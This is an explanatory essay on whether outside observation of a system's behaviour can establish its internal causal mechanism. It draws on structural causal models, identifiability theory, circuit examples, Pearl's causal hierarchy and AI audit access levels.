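# Can Observing a System's Behaviour from Outside Establish Its Internal Causal Structure?

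## What is being verified, and what would count as knowing the mechanism?

People often judge how a system works from what it does, as an economist does with a market or an auditor does with a program whose code is secret. A simple example is a sealed box with a button on its lid and a wire coming out of its side. The wire carries current only while someone holds the button down. Most people would guess that the button closes a circuit directly, as in a doorbell, but it could also send a radio signal to a hidden computer, which runs a calculation and signals a relay in the box to close the circuit. Someone who has access only to the button and the wire sees the same thing in either case.

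To that person the box is a *black box*, a system whose inputs and outputs are all that is available. Here the input is the button's position and the output is the current. The description "a switch that the button closes" is a *reference model*, an explicit account of how the system is supposed to work, which the examiner compares with the real system. The box and the reference model show *behavioural agreement* if they give the same outputs for the inputs compared, such as a hundred presses.

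A claim that two systems behave the same way must specify which inputs were compared. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two hypotheses about a system as behaviourally equivalent under a fixed evaluation regime if they assign the same probability to every set of data the tests could produce. This equivalence implies nothing about inputs outside the tests. For example, a hundred presses in the daytime don't show what happens if the remote computer shuts down at midnight.

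Stating what the two boxes differ in requires a notation for causes. A common choice is the *structural causal model*, a set of variables each of which has its own equation, computing it from its direct causes and from outside influences. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, introduces the idea with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y:

x = u_X
y = βx + u_Y

The two u terms stand for everything else that affects the disease and the symptom, and the model does not explain them. In the structural reading, the variable on the left of each equation gets its value from the terms on the right. We can rearrange the last line as x = (y − u_Y)/β, but that does not mean the symptom produces the disease.

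For the two boxes, let B be the button, C the contact that closes the circuit and W the current in the wire, each either 1 (on) or 0 (off). In the switch version, C = B and W = C. The radio version adds a variable for the signal, R, with R = B, C = R and W = C. Substitution gives W = B for both, so pressing the button cannot distinguish them.

An *intervention* can distinguish the two boxes. It sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding the variable's usual causes, and Pearl writes it as do(X = x). In the model, the constant x replaces the equation for X and every other equation stays the same; *Unintended Consequences* (2026) uses the same construction. Jamming the radio is do(R = 0). This stops the current in the radio box even though the button is still down, whereas the switch box has no R to set, so its current keeps flowing. An intervention doesn't have to be a human action.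 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as a causal process that comes from outside in the appropriate way, so a thunderstorm that blocked the signal would count, provided it did not also affect the wire by some other route.

A *mechanism* consists of the internal variables and causal relations by which a system turns inputs into outputs, at a stated level of description. In the radio box, it is the chain from button to signal to contact to current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most philosophers of science can accept, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. The entry contrasts a model of a mechanism with a purely phenomenal model, which covers inputs and outputs but leaves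 out the internal causal structure. The equation W = B is a phenomenal model. In a model of a mechanism, the variables have to correspond to parts or activities of the real system, and the dependencies to causal relations among them. The model can leave out a lot, but it has to describe how the system actually works, not just how it might have worked. If the box contains a radio, the switch model describes only how it might have worked.

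### Five kinds of evidence

An examiner can learn about a system in five ways. The table gives an example of each for the button box and for a neural network, a program made of many simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, are set by training.

| Kind of evidence | Button box | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Watching behaviour | Recording when other people press and when current flows | Reading logs of conversations with users |
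| Choosing inputs | Pressing in patterns of one's own design | Writing test questions |
| Reading internal states | Opening the lid and measuring voltages | Recording activations, the values that inner units take |
| Changing internal states | Jamming the radio or cutting a lead | Overwriting activations or altering weights |
| Knowing how it was built | Having the circuit diagram | Having the training data and training code |

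Outside observation includes choosing a system's inputs and watching its behaviour, but not reading or changing its internal states. An examiner limited to outside observation may well know how the system was built, but that knowledge is not an observation of its behaviour.

AI auditors use a different vocabulary, based on what the system's owner lets them do. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four forms of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets auditors design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities from which the system samples its words. White-box access gives auditors everything inside the system, including the weights, and lets them train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, source code, training data and the developer's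 own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and outside-the-box access as separate.

These categories suit a contract between an auditor and a company, but they are too coarse for questions about mechanism. Black-box access covers both watching a system and choosing its inputs, and white-box access covers both reading internal states and changing them. The term "grey-box" is also used inconsistently, so the label alone does not establish whether an auditor examined the model's internals. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of the tools a system called, but no access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues use the term for access that can include inner activations.

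The line between outside and inside also depends on what the examiner's instruments can detect. A radio link takes time, and a fast enough clock might show a delay between press and current that a plain switch would not have. If the delay counts as part of the output, the two boxes no longer behave the same, although a builder could add a delay to the switch. A similar question arises for chain of thought, the intermediate text that some language models write before the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes it as black-box access when evaluators can see it. That seems right, because the system outputs this text, however accurately it describes the computation behind the answer.

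Knowledge of how a system was built can turn behavioural data into a claim about its internals. *Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on models of internal structure, gives an example. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but definite biases. The counts alone give the frequency of each face, but not the shape of a die. In 1979 E. T. Jaynes added what he knew about dice, which is that they are roughly cubes, with 3 opposite 4, and that the pips remove a little material from each face. He also guessed that the maker's last cut would be the hardest to get even, which would leave one axis slightly longer or shorter than the other two. Combining this with Wolf's counts, he inferred that the white die was a little short along its 3–4 axis. Anyone with the die and calipers could check this. The analysis did not show how much shorter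 the axis was, and the conclusion depends on his guess about the last cut.

### Three things one may want to know

The modest target is the input–output function, which gives the system's output for each input. A sorting program has a simple one, which maps any list of numbers to the same numbers in order.

Verifying the causal relations among a system's internal parts is more demanding. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest. If a chat service refuses a request, the refusal may come from the language model or from a filter in front of it. The user sees the same refusal either way, but removing the filter would change the behaviour only if the refusal came from the filter.

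*Gears vs Behavior* offers a usable test for telling these two targets apart. Suppose a gearbox has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other, and a statistical model fitted to hundreds of thousands of measurements predicts the wheel's rotation from the crank's very precisely. The model is equally accurate whether the box holds three gears or five. A claim is about the internals if opening the box could show it to be false even though it gets all the external behaviour right. Knowing the gears lets us predict what happens if someone attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than in any of the measurements, or throws a switch on the box that disconnects the gears. A model fitted to past rotations may not predict these cases correctly.

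The remaining target is a higher-level description, such as an algorithm or a goal. Insertion sort and quicksort, for example, compute the same function by different algorithms. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. Quicksort picks one number, divides the rest into smaller and larger, and sorts each group in the same way. But a programmer can write insertion sort with loops or as a procedure that calls itself, and most people would say that the two programs share an algorithm even though their internal steps differ. Goals are harder to identify. A program that wins a racing game may track the other cars and plan ahead, or it may react to whatever is on the screen, and we can't tell which from the win alone.

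### When evidence settles a question

Whether evidence settles any of these matters is a question about identifiability, and the definition has three ingredients. There is a class 𝓜 of models under consideration. There is a map E that takes each model M to the evidence E(M) which it would produce. And there is a question Q, which has an answer Q(M) in each model. The question is *identifiable* if models with the same evidence always give it the same answer:

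E(M₁) = E(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂), for all M₁ and M₂ in 𝓜.

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the definition in this general form and also allow a question to be identifiable at one body of evidence e but not at others. Pearl's definition for causal quantities is a special case in which E(M) is the probability distribution of the observed variables and 𝓜 contains the models that satisfy stated assumptions. *What can be estimated?* (2019) calls E the forward mapping and likens it to a viewing operation. The word "forward" fits because E runs from model to evidence, while the examiner has to work back from the evidence to the model.

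The models in 𝓜 that share the evidence e form an *equivalence class*, meaning that the evidence cannot tell them apart. The set of their answers to Q is what Basse and Bojinov call the identification region. If the region contains only one answer, the evidence settles the question. If it contains several, but fewer than 𝓜 allows, the result is *partial identification*. If it contains every answer 𝓜 allows, the evidence rules out none of them.

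Suppose the gearbox contains a single row of three to six gears, the two end gears are the same size, and the examiner sees the crank and the wheel turn. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so the wheel turns the same way as the crank if the number of gears is odd and the opposite way if it is even. The sizes of the gears in between do not affect the wheel's speed. If the examiner sees the crank and wheel turn the same way, the equivalence class is {3, 5}. The question "Is the number of gears odd?" is then identified, but "How many gears are there?" is only partially identified, because the answer could be three or five. An assumption removes models from 𝓜. For example, if the box is assumed to have room for at most four gears, the answer is three.

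More observations would not help. Basse and Bojinov trace this point to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 distinguished problems caused by a finite sample from problems of identifiability, which would remain even with infinitely many observations.

Partial identification often yields a range of possible values. Basse and Bojinov work through the case of missing data, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 80% of a population answers a question on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average answer of 0.5. The other 20% could average anything from 0 to 1. The average for the whole population therefore lies between 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0) and 0.6 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1), and the data cannot narrow this range further.

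An equivalence class is defined relative to one kind of evidence, and another kind can split it. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, shows this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones and then crossed the offspring among themselves. His theory predicts round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in the ratio 9:3:3:1 in the second generation. McCormick compares it with a deliberately crude rival that has no inheritance, in which shape and colour are two separate coin flips that each produce the more common trait three times in four. Since ¾ × ¾ is 9/16, and so on for the other types, the rival matches the pooled counts exactly. The theories' predictions differ once the experimenter records which plants produced which offspring and adds other crosses. For a cross between a first-generation hybrid and a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's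 theory predicts the four types in equal numbers, while the rival still predicts 9:3:3:1.

### Why the level of description has to be stated

Choosing 𝓜 and Q also means choosing a level of detail. If we describe the boxes by their gears, the three-gear box and the five-gear box are different mechanisms, and turning the crank does not reveal which one is present. If we describe each box only as a rigid linkage that passes rotation on unchanged, they are the same mechanism, and the evidence does identify it within the class just considered. The same observations can therefore be enough for the examiner to know the mechanism at one level of detail but not at another.

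The object has no single correct level of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms explains that what belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the chosen phenomenon, and that a different phenomenon generally leads to a different division into parts. The radio signal, not the paint on the box, helps explain the current in the wire, but the paint matters instead when the question is why the box gets hot in the sun.

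The word "level" has more than one sense. In the literature on mechanisms, a lower level contains the working parts of something at a higher level, as gas molecules are parts of a balloon that expands when heated. An algorithm is "higher" than a program in a different sense, because it leaves out detail and the program is not one of its parts. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn of this sort of equivocation and add that their claims about levels of mechanisms do not carry over to levels of size or complexity.

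A usable mechanism claim therefore lists its variables and the physical thing each one stands for. For the switch, B is the position of the button, C is whether two pieces of metal touch, and the button moves the metal directly. An examiner who is allowed to open the box can check each of these. Without this list, the owner of the radio box can reply that the button is in effect a switch, and the owner is right at the level of W = B.

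## Why does agreement on every output not reveal the mechanism?

The owner of the button box can always object that a hundred presses were too few. A logic circuit with two inputs has only four possible input combinations, so an examiner can try them all, but the outputs still do not establish how the circuit works.

### Two circuits for one function

Exclusive-or is the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Call the inputs a and b and the output y. Circuit A computes the function as "at least one, but not both":

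u = a OR b
v = a AND b
y = u AND NOT v

Circuit B computes it as "only the first, or only the second":

p = a AND NOT b
q = NOT a AND b
y = p OR q

| Input ab | u | v | Output of A | p | q | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two output columns are the same. Forcing v to 0 in circuit A reduces its last equation to y = u, so the outputs for 00, 01, 10 and 11 become 0, 1, 1, 1. Forcing q to 0 in circuit B leaves y = p, and the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 0.

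Perhaps this compares the wrong wires, and v in circuit A really corresponds to p in circuit B. Forcing each inner wire to each value rules that out:

| Forced in A | Outputs | Forced in B | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | p = 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| u = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | p = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| v = 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | q = 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| v = 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | q = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

No set of outputs on the left appears on the right, so the circuits respond differently however we pair up their wires. This difference matters when predicting what a fault will do. If v gets stuck at 0, circuit A gives the wrong output only when both inputs are on, while if q gets stuck at 0, circuit B gives the wrong output only when b is on alone.

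Something similar happens in systems that nobody designed gate by gate. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small neural networks to read six binary digits one at a time and report after each whether the number of 1s so far was odd, which amounts to applying exclusive-or repeatedly. There are only 64 such sequences, and all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of inner units that carried the running answer. A group counted if replacing its values with those from another sequence changed the network's answer to match that sequence more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These networks are a more realistic case than the two circuits but a less pure one, because accuracy only measures whether an answer is right, and the networks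 may still have differed slightly in the probabilities they gave to each answer.

### The argument

The verdict of an output test depends only on the outputs. If E(M) stands for the outputs of model M on the inputs tested, the verdict is V(M) = g(E(M)), where g is the examiner's rule. Different mechanisms can give identical outputs. If circuits A and B do, then E(A) = E(B), so V(A) = V(B) for every possible rule g. An output test therefore cannot answer a question such as "does any inner wire come on when both inputs are on?", because the answer is yes for circuit A and no for circuit B.

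Few people dispute the second premise. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, treats it as part of what it means to describe a system by its behaviour alone. It is also easy to prove for circuits. Adding two NOT gates in a row to any wire doesn't change the output, so every function has infinitely many circuits that compute it. Most of these circuits differ only trivially, but circuits A and B show that some differ in ways that matter.

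A complete output test establishes one causal fact, how y responds to a and b, but it doesn't establish the causal relations between those inputs and y. Whether the test identifies the mechanism also depends on which models are under consideration. If the only manufacturer of exclusive-or circuits has only ever made circuit A, four correct outputs do identify the mechanism, but only in combination with that fact about the manufacturer.

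### Choosing an input is already an intervention

An examiner who sets a to 1 performs the intervention do(a = 1), so output testing seems to be more than observation.

An experimenter who chooses the inputs can distinguish systems that look the same to someone who only watches. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) put two artificial agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. One agent had trained only in mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. The other had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill. When the researchers only watched the agents in mazes of the first kind, each went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then placed the pill without regard to the floor. With the pill on the left, the agent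 trained on all four combinations still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor. The causal hierarchy theorem, which the next section explains, generalises this gap between watching and intervening.

But these two agents had different input–output functions. They behave differently in a maze with sand on the floor and the pill on the right, which the researchers found by building such mazes. Circuits A and B have no untried input that could tell them apart. The four rows of the first table already cover every way an examiner can set the inputs a and b, and setting these inputs leaves u, v, p and q to follow their own equations.

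Choosing a system's inputs can sometimes establish a coarse fact about its internal structure. Déletang and colleagues also consider an agent that has to remember something on its way through a maze. It could store the information in its internal memory or use its surroundings as a reminder, for example by keeping to one side of a corridor. Moving the agent partway through would spoil the reminder. If the agent still chose correctly, and nothing else in the maze carried the information, it would have to be holding the information internally. This inference works because every system with that behaviour must share that feature, but it does not show how the agent stores the information.

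Social scientists face the same limit with randomised experiments. A trial may show that a training course gets more people into work without showing whether they learned something useful or the certificate impressed employers. In *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) address the criticism that experiments give only a "black box view of causality". In *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (2012), the slides for a talk on this work, they propose looking for alternative experimental designs and the minimum assumptions each would need to identify a mechanism.

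### A mismatch can refute a model

An intact circuit A gives 1 on input 01. If the examiner sees 0, that single observation shows that the box does not contain an intact circuit A. So output tests do seem to tell us something about mechanisms.

A mismatch between a model's results and measurements can count against the model, but a match does not show that the model is right. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discuss this asymmetry in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, which covers computer models of groundwater and of the chemistry of rocks. Some of these models bore on public decisions, such as whether to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and modellers had taken to calling them "verified" or "validated" when their results matched measurements. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to stay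 home and revise a paper if it rains. Finding that person at home does not show that it is raining, because they may have stayed in on a sunny day to finish the paper. The mistake, known as affirming the consequent, is to conclude "the model is right" from "if the model is right, we will see this result" and "we see this result".

The inference fails because another model might produce the same result. Earth scientists call this nonuniqueness and philosophers call it underdetermination. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of similarities between the animals of Africa and South America. Supporters of continental drift cited these as evidence, but other geologists thought that land bridges between the continents explained them equally well. According to the paper, scientists can choose between two models that produce the same results only on grounds beyond the evidence, such as simplicity,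 elegance or personal preference. This seems right for a fixed body of evidence, but other kinds of evidence later settled the question in favour of drift, much as new crosses separated Mendel's theory from its coin-flipping rival.

Oreskes and colleagues also argue that nobody can verify a model of nature because natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs the properties of the rock at every point, and nobody has measured them all. The circuits, by contrast, have only two inputs and no hidden influences, so an examiner can verify their input–output function completely by testing all four input combinations. The mechanism is still undetermined, so nonuniqueness alone is enough to prevent the examiner from inferring it from the outputs.

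A mismatch also does not prove that the design is wrong. If the box gives 0 on input 01, the lead to b might be loose. Any test relies on auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumption that the leads are connected, and any of these could be at fault instead. Two errors can also cancel. If the examiner's output lamp is wired backwards, a circuit that computes the opposite of exclusive-or will pass. Modellers in the earth sciences often adjust a model until it fits, which hides errors further. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that later checked the forecasts of such models. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the model misrepresented the system or the system had changed.

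Still, data that cannot confirm a model can sometimes refute it. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, base a testing procedure on this. A digital twin is a simulation that predicts how a real process, such as a patient's illness, would respond to different actions. Hospital records cannot confirm a twin without further assumptions, because they show only the results of treatments that doctors chose, possibly for reasons the records leave out. But the records do limit the answer to a range, as in the survey with missing answers. If 80% of patients received a drug and then averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average with everyone on the drug would lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A twin that predicts 0.7 is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons were. The records cannot rule out a twin that predicts 0.45 or one that predicts 0.55, although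 at most one of them can be right.

This procedure tests only the twin's predictions, not how the twin works inside. It cannot distinguish circuit A from circuit B because they predict the same output for every input, so any output that refutes one also refutes the other.

### Agreement should raise confidence

The most natural objection is that a model deserves more confidence after passing many tests than after passing none, even if the tests don't prove it correct. Oreskes and colleagues agree that a model becomes more probable as confirming observations grow in number and variety.

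Bayes' rule shows how much the tests raise the probability of the circuits that match the results. Suppose that before any tests the examiner gives circuit A a probability of 0.5, circuit B 0.3, and a plain OR gate 0.2. The OR gate agrees with exclusive-or except on input 11, where it gives 1 instead of 0. The examiner tries the inputs in order, and the box gives the exclusive-or output each time.

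| | Circuit A | Circuit B | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After 00, 01 and 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After 11 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The first three results change nothing, because all three candidates predicted them. The fourth eliminates the OR gate, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. So confidence in circuit A did go up, and the examiner is now certain that the box computes exclusive-or. But the ratio of A to B was 5 to 3 at the start and is still 5 to 3. With D for the test results, Bayes' rule for the ratio is

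P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

and the first factor on the right is always 1, because the two circuits predict the same results. A thousand more presses would leave circuit A at 0.625. If the examiner had also allowed for a third exclusive-or circuit, it would have ended up lower.

This is also why the variety of tests matters more than their number. Tests raise confidence in a model by eliminating rivals that would have failed them, and here only the test on 11 could do that. Agreement can make us confident that the system has a feature if every surviving rival has it too. Otherwise, how confident we should be depends on how probable the surviving rivals without that feature were to begin with.

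How much weight the 5 to 3 ratio deserves depends on its source. It might come from sales records showing that the manufacturer ships five of circuit A for every three of circuit B, which would be good evidence, though not evidence from the outputs. It might instead come from a preference for simplicity, since circuit A needs one fewer NOT gate, but that is a weaker basis. Oreskes and colleagues remark that there is little empirical evidence that simple accounts are more likely to be true.

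Measuring an inner wire would change the ratio of the two circuits' probabilities. On input 11, both inner wires are on in circuit A and off in circuit B. If the examiner tests one of these wires with a meter that is wrong one time in ten, a reading of 1 is nine times as likely under circuit A. That reading would raise the ratio of A to B from 5:3 to 15:1, and the probability of circuit A from 0.625 to about 0.94.

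He and colleagues found the same pattern in a pair of noisy networks. One is a recurrent network in which each of four units reads the other three, and the other is a chain in which signals only travel forward. The researchers set the input, read the output two steps later, and chose the noise so that both networks give each output with exactly the same probability. However many such trials are run, they provide no evidence about which network is present. If it is the recurrent network, recording a single unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 in its favour after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The equivalence holds only for outputs read at that delay, and reading them at other times might reveal a difference.

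### Agreement with a causal model

So far the reference model has been compared with the system by its outputs alone. It may seem that a stricter definition would avoid the problem, one that requires the system to match a causal model. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, offers a definition that sounds like this. It concerns language models, which people increasingly use to simulate other things, such as the participants in a survey. On this definition a system simulates something for an observer if the observer's causal model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the system, which means roughly that the simple model and the detailed system give matching results. In symbols, the condition is

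M_O(Pr_O) = τ_O(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side is the distribution of outcomes that the observer's model predicts. The right side is the distribution of the language model's outputs after the mapping τ_O translates them into the observer's terms. If the two are close but not equal, the simulation is approximate.

Simmons's example is a fair coin. In the observer's model, the coin starts in one of two states, each with probability 0.5. One state makes it land heads and the other makes it land tails. The observer prompts the language model with "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin", each a third of the time, and interprets "Heads" and "Tails" as the coin's two sides. For every prompt, the language model assigns probability 0.51 to "Heads" and 0.49 to "Tails".

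Whether this counts as a good simulation depends on how the program picks a word from these probabilities. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable word, so the answer is always "Heads". For two outcomes, total variation distance is the difference in the probability of heads. Here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and Simmons measured 0.500. Top-2 sampling picks between the two most probable words in proportion to their probabilities, so the distance should be 0.51 − 0.5 = 0.01. Simmons measured about 0.011.

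The definition allows interventions on the coin, such as setting it to land heads, but Simmons assumes that the observer never intervenes, to keep the note short. The comparison therefore does not test the causal part of the observer's model. None of the prompts mentions the coin's starting state, so a language model that passed perfectly would still give "Tails" half the time even if the observer imagined a coin that was certain to land heads. The observer could add a prompt that describes such a coin, but that would be choosing another input rather than intervening.

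The calculation also averages over the prompts. A language model might always answer "Heads" to "flip a coin", always answer "Tails" to "toss a coin", and answer "Heads" half the time and "Tails" half the time to "simulate a coin". It would give heads half the time overall, so its distance from the fair coin would be zero and it would count as a perfect simulation. Anyone who looked at the prompts separately would notice that the answers to the first two never vary.

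The example also contains no internal variables. It represents the language model as input words, random numbers and output words, without the layers of computation in between. To test those layers, an examiner would have to add them to the example's causal model and change them, for instance by swapping internal values between runs. A later section discusses the difficulties of that method. None of this counts against Simmons's definition as an account of simulation, which he takes to be relative to an observer. For an observer whose model lists only a, b and y, circuit A and circuit B both simulate exclusive-or perfectly.

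## What can be learned about causes by watching without intervening?

The examiner of the exclusive-or circuits could set both inputs. Someone who only watches a system has less information, because other people or chance determine which inputs occur. They may not even be able to tell which of two visible things causes the other.

Imagine a panel with two lamps, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they match (both on or both off) 90% of the time. An observer who records the panel for long enough finds these proportions:

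| | Y off | Y on |
|---|---|---|
| X off | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X on | 0.05 | 0.45 |

At least three wirings produce this table. A coin flip may set X, while Y copies X except for a random fault one time in ten. Y may drive X in the same way. Or a hidden coin flip may set X exactly and Y with the same fault rate, so that neither lamp affects the other. Let U and H be fair coin flips, let N be 1 when the fault occurs and 0 otherwise, and write ⊕ for exclusive-or:

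X drives Y: X = U, Y = X ⊕ N
Y drives X: Y = U, X = Y ⊕ N
Hidden coin: X = H, Y = H ⊕ N

Both lamps are on with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in every case, and the other entries agree too, so a longer recording would not help. Forcing a lamp on does help:

| Wiring | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | P(X=1 \| do(Y=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y drives X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

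Forcing X on replaces its equation with X = 1. If X drives Y, then Y = 1 ⊕ N, which is on 90% of the time. Under the other two wirings, Y is still on half the time. The experiment on X therefore shows whether X drives Y. If X doesn't, only the experiment on Y can distinguish the remaining two wirings.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three layers, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) treats as a formal hierarchy. The first, association, covers what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as P(Y=1 | X=1), which is 0.9 for the lamps. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone set a variable, such as P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a case that in fact went differently, such as whether Y would have been on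 if X had been off, when in fact X was on and Y was off.

A complete structural causal model is enough to answer all three kinds of question. For a counterfactual, we work out what the outside influences must have been, keep them fixed, and recompute the outcome with the changed variable. If X drives Y through the equations above and we see X on and Y off, the fault must have occurred, so N = 1. With N still 1 and X off, Y would have been 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, so it would have been on.

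Suppose instead that Y follows X 80% of the time, is stuck on for 10% and is stuck off for the other 10%. Y is again on with probability 0.9 when X is on and 0.1 when X is off, whether or not someone forced X. No experiment on the two lamps can distinguish this fault from the earlier one. Yet with this fault, if X was on and Y was off, Y must have been stuck off, so it would have been off even if X had been off.

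Something can also appear helpful at one layer and harmful at another. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a model of a drug that saves every patient with a natural resistance to a disease, while all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant people have. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. Under the doctors' actual practice, 44% survive, which is better than under either policy. A counterfactual calculation from the model shows that the drug would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died.

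### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues concerns all structural causal models without causal loops over a fixed, finite list of observed variables. A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a model M*, if every model that agrees with M* on all the lower layer's probabilities also agrees with it on all the higher layer's. Under the general definition of identifiability, this means that if the evidence E(M) is everything in the lower layer, it identifies everything in the higher layer. The theorem is that the models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero.

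Here "almost never" means "with measure zero". If we group together the models that agree on all three layers, each group corresponds to a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where a collapse occurs take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area in a square. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability 0 of being at one of these points. Exceptions still exist, however. For example, if a coin sets lamp X and lamp Y copies it without fault, experiments settle every counterfactual about the lamps, because there are no faults to be uncertain about.

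Such exceptions occur in the step from experiments to counterfactuals, but not in the step from watching to intervening if there are at least two variables. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for any such model, one can build a rival with the same observational probabilities but different effects of interventions. If the variables depend on one another, the rival can have a single hidden variable that sets them all, as the hidden coin did in the lamp example, which also added a fault. If the variables are independent, the rival can contain an effect that never shows up in ordinary operation.

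In one example of causation without correlation, X and Y depend on two hidden fair coins. X is on when the coins match. Y is on when the first coin lands heads, and also when X is on while the first coin shows tails and the second heads. Without intervention, that second condition never occurs, because X is off whenever the coins differ, so X and Y look like unrelated coin flips. Forcing X on makes the condition occur a quarter of the time, which raises the probability that Y is on from 1/2 to 3/4. A missing correlation therefore doesn't prove that there is no effect.

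Observation can fail to determine what an intervention would do even when a system has no randomness. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite, deterministic version of this problem, in which models fit the same recorded history of an individual case but predict different effects from an intervention.

Causal inference is still possible, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as ruling it out. The theorem shows that some higher-layer questions remain open, but others may have answers. It also allows every possible model, whereas an investigator often knows something about the system. "Almost all" refers to volume in a space of models, which is a poor guide to the systems people build. Engineers often want one part to copy another exactly, which a random draw from that space would almost never produce.

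A system's known structure can also make questions from different layers coincide. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that for language models, observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities all take the same form if we condition only on the root variable, which has no causes within the model. The observational probability still concerns what happened, whereas the counterfactual one concerns what might have happened. The result relies on knowing how language models are structured, so it would not help an observer who had only the recorded text and did not know what produced it.

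### Could an observer verify an exception?

Experiments settle every counterfactual only in rare cases, and the system at hand may be one of them. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that no amount of data could establish that it is.

They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of wrongly accepting it stays below a fixed bound at every sample size. If it is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 1 as the sample grows. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads more than half the time is verifiable in this sense, but the hypothesis that it lands heads exactly half the time is not, because at any sample size, a coin with a probability of heads close enough to 0.5 would produce almost the same data.

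In general, the verifiable hypotheses are the open sets in the weak topology. Roughly, if such a hypothesis is true of one probability distribution, it is also true of every distribution close enough to it. Ibeling and Icard show that the cases in which experiments fix all counterfactuals form a *meager* set. A meager set is a countable union of sets, each with so many gaps that every open region contains a smaller open region outside it. In this setting a meager set contains no open region, so no part of it is verifiable. This remains true even if the investigator gets a fresh result from every conceivable experiment at each step.

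For the lamps, a single failure would refute the claim of perfect copying, but a million faultless trials do not prove it, because they do not rule out a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. Even a fault that rare would leave it uncertain what Y would have done. So experiments cannot verify any assumption strong enough to justify all counterfactual inferences from them. An engineer with the wiring diagram may still have good reason to believe such an assumption.

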